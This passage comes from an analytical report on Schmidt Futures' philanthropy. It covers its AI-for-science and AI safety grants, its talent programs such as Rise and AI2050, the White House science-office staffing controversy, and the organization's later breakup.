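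Schmidt Futures had ties to the study beyond paying for it. Feldman was a member of the Academies' Board on Research Data and Information, which launched the study with two other boards. Schneider, whose climate project Schmidt Futures funded, was on the committee. Feldman stressed that the committee was free to interpret its task as it saw fit, but one grantee was a noticeable presence among nine members assessing the kind of work the grant paid for.

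The committee studied "automated research workflows", which combine computing, laboratory automation and AI, often in a loop where each result shapes the next experiment. It held a public workshop in March 2020. Its report, *Automated Research Workflows for Accelerated Discovery* (National Academies, May 2022), concluded that these workflows could speed up discovery "by orders of magnitude".

The examples in the Academies' press release, *Automated Research Workflows Are Speeding Pace of Scientific Discovery* (Frueh, 2022), are impressive but narrower. The release reports that automation and machine learning were cutting the synthesis and testing of materials from nine months to five days, a roughly 54-fold speedup. But a three-year project that spends nine months on this stage would still take about two and a quarter years. In drug discovery, an algorithm that chose its own experiments found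 57% of the active compounds after 2.5% of the possible tests. A traditional approach found 20%, a little over a third as many.

The committee made five recommendations. Funders and scientific societies should support open and reproducible workflows, and the research community should control the most important infrastructure even where companies supply parts of it. Funders should pay for the long-term maintenance of software and data archives. Universities should train people who understand both a scientific field and software engineering, and give them proper careers. Institutions should reward teamwork and the sharing of software, and governments and researchers should work out how to use sensitive data without exposing it.

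These recommendations were addressed to funders in general, with no agency, budget or deadline attached, so it is hard to tell whether anyone followed them. No agency decision can be clearly traced to the study. In June 2025 ITIF, a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to support "self-driving labs", which combine AI and robotics to run experiments. It put this first among its recommendations in *Comments to Senators Heinrich and Rounds Regarding the American Science Acceleration Project* (2025), which suggests it thought existing support was insufficient. Researchers at the US Department of Energy's laboratories have also worked on autonomous discovery, but for their own reasons.

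### Whether AI safety was an early priority

Schmidt Futures seems to have made no documented grants before 2022 for AI safety, meaning research on preventing AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. The 2018 goals were about using AI more widely, and Inside Philanthropy contrasted Schmidt's enthusiasm with the caution of other donors who were "tapping the brakes". MIT did say that the Quest would encourage researchers to study the effects of their work on society, but that aim is broader and vaguer than safety research.

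The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation did not describe any of its 2021 grants as funding for AI safety. The closest were $1 million for a Harvard program on technology and public purpose and $106,470 for a "TikTok Observatory". One year's tax return from one foundation cannot rule out a safety grant, especially since the company behind Schmidt Futures did not have to disclose its grants. But a donor who considered safety a priority would probably have mentioned it publicly, and Schmidt Futures apparently did not in these years.

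### The national commission on AI

From 2018 to 2021, Eric Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a public body that Congress created to advise on AI and national defence. Its recommendations were not part of Schmidt Futures' programs.

The separation became less clear when the commission ended, because philanthropic money then paid to continue work that had started in government. In October 2021 the Schmidts formed the Special Competitive Studies Project to make recommendations on AI and America's long-term competitiveness. Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director, ran it. The project began inside the Schmidt Fund, which spent $2.0 million on it that year. The fund's tax return for that year shows this spending but no grant for AI safety.

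### AI2050

Schmidt Futures launched AI2050, a program devoted to AI, in February 2022. The Schmidts committed $125 million to it over five years, and Eric Schmidt chaired it with James Manyika, an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. The program asked researchers to imagine that by 2050 AI had turned out very well for society, and to work out which problems people must have solved to get there. To guide the awards, Schmidt Futures published a list of "hard problems" that covered both the opportunities and the risks.

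Safety was now an explicit but limited part of the work. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the first five fellows, was working on a form of programming meant to make AI easier to interpret and "provably" safe, meaning that a mathematical proof would guarantee certain behaviour. The others were Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist; Percy Liang, who studied large general-purpose models; Daniela Rus, who was developing algorithms inspired by the brain; and John Tasioulas, a philosopher.

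There is no published figure for safety's share of the $125 million. A rough estimate is possible for one group, the 19 early-career fellows chosen for 2023, who were to share up to $5.5 million (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). Two were clearly safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. If each received the maximum of $300,000, together they accounted for about 11% of the $5.5 million. Counting everyone who worked on making AI more robust or easier to interpret would give a much higher share. Other fellows studied energy storage, greenhouse gases and the economics of AI.

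The program stayed this broad as it grew. Its third group of fellows received $12 million, according to Penn Engineering's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI*. In November 2025 Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced $18 million for 28 more fellows, whose projects included automated "AI scientists", trustworthy models and medical research.

Schmidt Futures also continued to put more money into using AI for science. It funded a program at Cambridge that trains young researchers in machine learning (Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery, *Accelerate Science*). In October 2022, eight months after AI2050 began, it announced $148 million for postdoctoral researchers who would bring AI into other sciences at universities including UC San Diego. This was more than the funding for all of AI2050, only part of which was for safety.

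### Safety funding in 2025 and 2026

Schmidt Sciences launched an AI safety program in 2025, seven years after Schmidt Futures appeared in public. Wikiwand's *Schmidt Sciences* reports that the charity put $10 million into 27 projects. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning who was developing ways to reduce AI's risks, and Zico Kolter, who was studying attacks on AI systems.

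This was a small part of the couple's giving. The Schmidt Fund's charitable spending was $316 million in 2024, according to returns collected by ProPublica. If the fund spent a similar amount in 2025 and provided the whole $10 million that year, the safety program received about 3% of its spending. AI2050 adds an unknown amount to that.

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered much larger grants. Through its call for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI, it sought research on why advanced models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar conditions or under pressure, how to measure and change what they learn, and how people can oversee systems whose answers they cannot check. A separate pilot offered $300,000 to $1 million a project for detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The charity also worked with Google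 DeepMind and other partners to offer up to $1 million a project for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

The trustworthy AI call set no total budget, but its upper tier offered from $1 million to more than $5 million per project. The previous year's entire safety program totaled $10 million.

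## From venture facility to betting on people, 2019 to 2026

In 2018 Schmidt Futures described itself mainly by its aims, such as using AI in science, but by the end of 2020 it described itself by the people it chose. Its best-known slogan, that it "bets early on exceptional people making the world better", dates from the later period.

The idea of betting on people took shape gradually. In the description of Schmidt Futures that Ohio State University printed in April 2018, people were one of three things to invest in, alongside platforms and partnerships, and ideas came before leaders in its hope to nurture "the best ideas and most promising leaders". A year later, in the Rhodes Trust's *2019 Class of Schmidt Science Fellows Announced*, Eric Schmidt said the mission was "to bet early on talented people" who might make the world better. This seems to be the earliest dated version of the idea.

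The old and new descriptions briefly overlapped. In the November 2019 release on Schmidt Ocean Institute's website, Schmidt Futures was still a "venture facility for public benefit", but one that focused on "finding exceptional people and helping them do more for others". The earliest dated use found of the exact slogan is in a press release of 16 November 2020, in which Rise (2020), the program for teenagers, opened its first round of applications. By then the standard description no longer included the phrase "venture facility".

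Schmidt Futures later applied the slogan to its whole history. In October 2021 it described betting early on exceptional people as the centre of its work "since the beginning" (Ammon News, *Schmidt Futures and Rhodes Trust Announce First Cohort of "Rise" Global Winners*). Two months later Eric Braverman, the chief executive, wrote that the name Schmidt Futures reflected a belief that people are "the futures investment most worth backing". The texts of 2017 and 2018 do not explain the name that way. The first program was a fellowship, which partly supports this account of the organization's history, but the Alliance for the American Dream, which began in 2018, was a contest for ideas. Braverman's earlier letter, Schmidt Futures' *2020 Year-End Reflections* (2020), in which he recalled 2017 as a year of "vision" and 2018 as one of "experimentation", fits the evidence better.

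### The argument for funding people

In Devex's November 2019 interview, *Eric and Wendy Schmidt commit $1B to support young talent*, Eric Schmidt said that particular people and teams had shaped his working life more than any idea had. He said that he and his wife gathered people first, listened to their ideas and then followed the best ones, rather than starting with a perfect idea and recruiting others to carry it out, as some people do.

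In its 2022 fact sheet, Schmidt Futures argued more generally that "the market for talent is broken." Many brilliant people never get a chance to show what they can do, or lack the tools and contacts to develop their ideas. Governments and businesses have the money to expand a good idea but often won't risk trying it first. A private donor can take that risk and let others copy whatever works. Stuart Feldman, the chief scientist, called this "a risk transfer strategy" in his January 2020 slides and wrote that Schmidt Futures looked for "exceptional talent with limited track records".

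Schmidt Futures did not spell out why such a market might fail, but the economic reason is sound. Someone who pays for a gifted teenager's education cannot own a share of what the teenager later discovers, so private investors will spend too little on such education, even when the benefit to society is large.

Whether a particular award is worth making depends on how much it changes the person's chances. In a simple form,

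value of an award = (p₁ − p₀) × V − c

where p₁ is the chance that the person achieves something important with the award, p₀ is the chance without it, V is what the achievement is worth to society and c is the cost of the award. Suppose an award costs $100,000, an important achievement is worth $10 million and 2% of winners produce one. If none of them would have managed it alone, each award is worth $200,000 and the donor comes out $100,000 ahead. If 1.5% would have managed it anyway, the award is worth only $50,000, half its cost. The donor sees the same successes in both cases.

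The slogan contains a tension, because the more obviously exceptional people are, the more likely a university, employer or investor is to help them anyway. The best bets are therefore people whom others have missed, and some of Schmidt Futures' programs did not look for them. Nineteen leading universities nominated the 28 people in the 2021 class of Schmidt Science Fellows, and 16 of the 28 came from seven of those universities: Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Caltech, Princeton, Berkeley and Oxford. A better justification for the fellowship is that it requires fellows to change fields. Another program, Schmidt Science Polymaths, backed recently tenured professors with "remarkable track records", as Braverman put it in Schmidt Futures' *End of Year Letter* (2022).

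### The $1 billion commitment and Rise

On 13 November 2019 the Schmidts committed $1 billion to finding and supporting talent. The commitment covered all their philanthropic initiatives, including the family foundation and the ocean institute, and they announced no deadline or breakdown. In 2021 they renewed the science fellowship, with a goal of at least five more years, and counted its funding towards the billion, so some of the new commitment went to an existing program. In March 2022 Inside Philanthropy could not determine how much the couple had paid out, but judged that they had publicly disbursed only a fraction of the money.

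Rise, which Schmidt Futures runs with the Rhodes Trust, was the main program under the commitment and the clearest attempt to find people others had missed. Anyone in the world aged 15 to 17 can apply. Applicants did not need a school nomination, and Rise did not judge them on grades or test scores alone. In the first round they recorded short videos about themselves, spent two months on their own project and commented on each other's work, mostly through a phone app. Rise then planned to interview up to 500 finalists online. It looked for perseverance, empathy and integrity as well as intelligence, and for people who needed "an extra boost".

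About 50,000 people from 178 countries applied in the first year. Rise chose 100 of them, from 42 countries. One winner, an Iraqi refugee in Germany, had built a prototype of a cheap hut for homeless people. The phone app must have put off some of the people Rise most wanted to reach, although there were other ways to apply. Wendy Schmidt expected "a learning curve", and the couple told Devex that supporting young people whose languages are not widely spoken would be difficult.

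Winners get help with university costs if they need it, a residential summit, equipment, mentoring and careers advice. They can also compete for money to start or expand a project. In the original announcement, Rise (2019), the organisers planned to set aside at least $5 million a year for these projects, or 5% of the $1 billion over ten years.

Rise's most unusual feature is its promise of lifelong support. Braverman complained that donors too often help brilliant young people "and then walk away". The promise is also a growing obligation, because a program that adds 100 people a year will have 1,000 to support within a decade, with the oldest still in their twenties.

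### What the winners' success can show

Schmidt Futures usually cited successful people as evidence for its method. At the end of 2021, it listed among its results that two of its grantees, David MacMillan and Josh Angrist, had won Nobel Prizes that year (Schmidt Futures, 2021). But MacMillan won for a type of catalysis he had published in 2000, and Angrist won for work, largely from the 1990s, on identifying causes by comparing similar groups of people. Schmidt Futures supported them for other work, MacMillan through a Princeton program on machine learning in research and Angrist through Avela, which works on school enrolment systems. The grants therefore cannot have caused the prizes, and neither was an early bet on its recipient.

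A year later Schmidt Futures reported a "144x impact return" in ten months. Zoe Schlag, one of its entrepreneurs in residence, had helped start organisations that later raised more than $57 million. Dividing $57 million by 144 gives about $400,000, presumably the size of the original grant. The figure therefore compares what other people invested with what Schmidt Futures gave. It counts all of that money as a return on the first donor's grant and does not measure what the money achieved.

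Rise could test its own effect fairly cheaply by following the finalists who just missed selection. Suppose 30 of the 100 winners in a class have founded a useful organisation by age 30, compared with 25 of the next 100 finalists. The award's effect would be about five points rather than 30. One class would be too small to establish this, because the standard error of the difference would be about six points, but ten classes would reduce it to about two. Better still, Rise could pick winners by lottery from the finalists its judges considered equally strong.

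Such a test would take a long time, because the first winners were only 20 to 22 years old in the summer of 2026. Most of what Schmidt Futures published about Rise in the program's early years concerned its reach, such as the number of applicants and the "more than 10 million young people" it said the program had reached by the end of 2022.

Economists have made such comparisons for other awards. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity*, studied people who had applied for fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health soon after their PhDs. The agency scores applications and mostly funds the best-scoring ones, so applicants just above and below the cut-off are very similar. Winning a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a gain of roughly 20%. That effect is much smaller than a list of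 winners' achievements would suggest.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, found a larger effect for a funder that deliberately backs people over projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds leading biomedical scientists for several years and lets them change direction or fail. The economists compared how the output of its investigators and of similar scientists who had won early-career prizes changed over time. Joining the institute raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

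The second study is the best evidence for Schmidt Futures' general approach. But the comparison was not randomized, and the institute may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do their best work. The scientists were also established researchers with large budgets, so the result is weak evidence about how to choose 16-year-olds. Schmidt Futures seems to have regarded that as an open question. Its Virtual Center for Advanced Potential announced it would pay $10,000 each for 50 ideas, including ideas on how best to identify and develop talent.

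### The White House science office

Schmidt Futures hoped that governments would expand what worked, which brought it close to officials and led to its most serious public controversy. On 28 March 2022, Alex Thompson reported in Politico that Eric Schmidt and Schmidt Futures had an "extraordinary, albeit private, role" in shaping the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. According to Inside Philanthropy's summary of the article, their involvement had prompted "repeated red flags" from the White House's internal watchdogs.

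The main issue was who paid the office's staff. Politico found that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the office, where he later became chief of staff, as Winters (2022) recounts in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that at least two employees were paid this way. The money went through a government fellowship program.

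Critics saw a conflict of interest because Schmidt had large investments in technologies the office advised on. He reportedly had a personal stake in Anthropic at the time; the AI company had named him as an investor in its $124 million funding round of May 2021.

The White House replied that officials had properly dealt with any ethical issues. Schmidt Futures responded on the day of the article in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), arguing that the office was chronically short of money and that the government had used pooled philanthropic funds to staff agencies for more than 25 years. It pointed out that the 1976 law creating the office encourages its director to use the staff and facilities of private organisations. Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 contributors to a fund at the Federation of American Scientists, that a neutral party administered the fund, and that it had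 no control over whom the fund supported. It added that its staff had no authority to make policy and had not done so.

This is a good answer to the charge that Schmidt Futures was giving orders, but a weaker one to the worry about access. A donor who doesn't choose the individual experts can still influence an office by helping to decide which kinds of expert it can afford.

The dispute returned in December 2022, when Politico reported that Schmidt was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the administration through the federation. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the science office the next month (Grassley, 2023). He acknowledged that Schmidt Futures was reportedly one of more than 20 backers of the federation's program, but cited Politico's report that White House officials had sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. If they did, the federation was less of a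 buffer than Schmidt Futures had suggested. According to InfluenceWatch, the White House denied that Schmidt or the federation had any control or influence, and Schmidt's spokesperson defended giving experts "the opportunity to work across sectors".

### What became of Schmidt Futures

Schmidt Futures began to break up in 2023. That August, Braverman left to start a charity called Telescope, according to Axios' *First look*. Feldman and Elizabeth Young McNally, who ran the talent programs, became joint chief executives. The Schmidts founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024, according to Eric Schmidt's website, and it took over the science work and AI2050.

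Tom Kalil, the chief innovation officer, left in May 2024 and set up Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises wealthy families on funding science and technology. He stayed involved in some Schmidt Futures projects, including Convergent Research, which supports nonprofit science start-ups. The Schmidts pledged Telescope's first funding and were Renaissance's founding donors, though Kalil would not tell The Chronicle of Philanthropy how much they gave (*How Philanthropy Can Fund a Tech Revolution*, 2024). In effect, they applied the same method to their own staff, backing people they knew to start something new.

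By May 2024, Schmidt Futures had a narrower scope and a different legal home. According to the revised questions and answers on its website, it now supported projects "at the intersection of talent and technology" that dealt with "specific, finite problems" and had links to the Schmidts' other philanthropy. The slogan was gone from the page. Schmidt Futures Projects, LLC, operated it "charitably" as a subsidiary of the Schmidt Fund, the couple's private foundation. Schmidt Futures had once presented its mix of charitable and commercial money as an advantage, but now described it as part of its "historic" activities.

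The new arrangement probably resolves much of the old complaint about secrecy, though it does not make the earlier company's records public. US tax law normally treats an LLC that a foundation wholly owns as part of the foundation. If the Schmidt Fund owns all of the new LLC, the LLC's grants should appear in the fund's public return, and the LLC cannot spend money on election campaigns.

Rise also moved away from the Schmidt Futures name. Schmidt Futures and the Rhodes Trust announced the October 2023 class in Rise's *Schmidt Futures and Rhodes Trust Recognize 100 Promising Young People* (2023). In September 2024, Rise (2024) announced the next 100 winners with the trust alone, bringing the total to 400, and described itself as one of Eric and Wendy Schmidt's initiatives.

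In April 2026 this was still the newest class in the list of press releases on Rise's website, and the site's menu had no link for applications. Rise may have paused or stopped choosing new winners, although at least one scholarship listing gave a deadline of July 2026. It is also unclear whether Schmidt Futures was still making grants under its own name.
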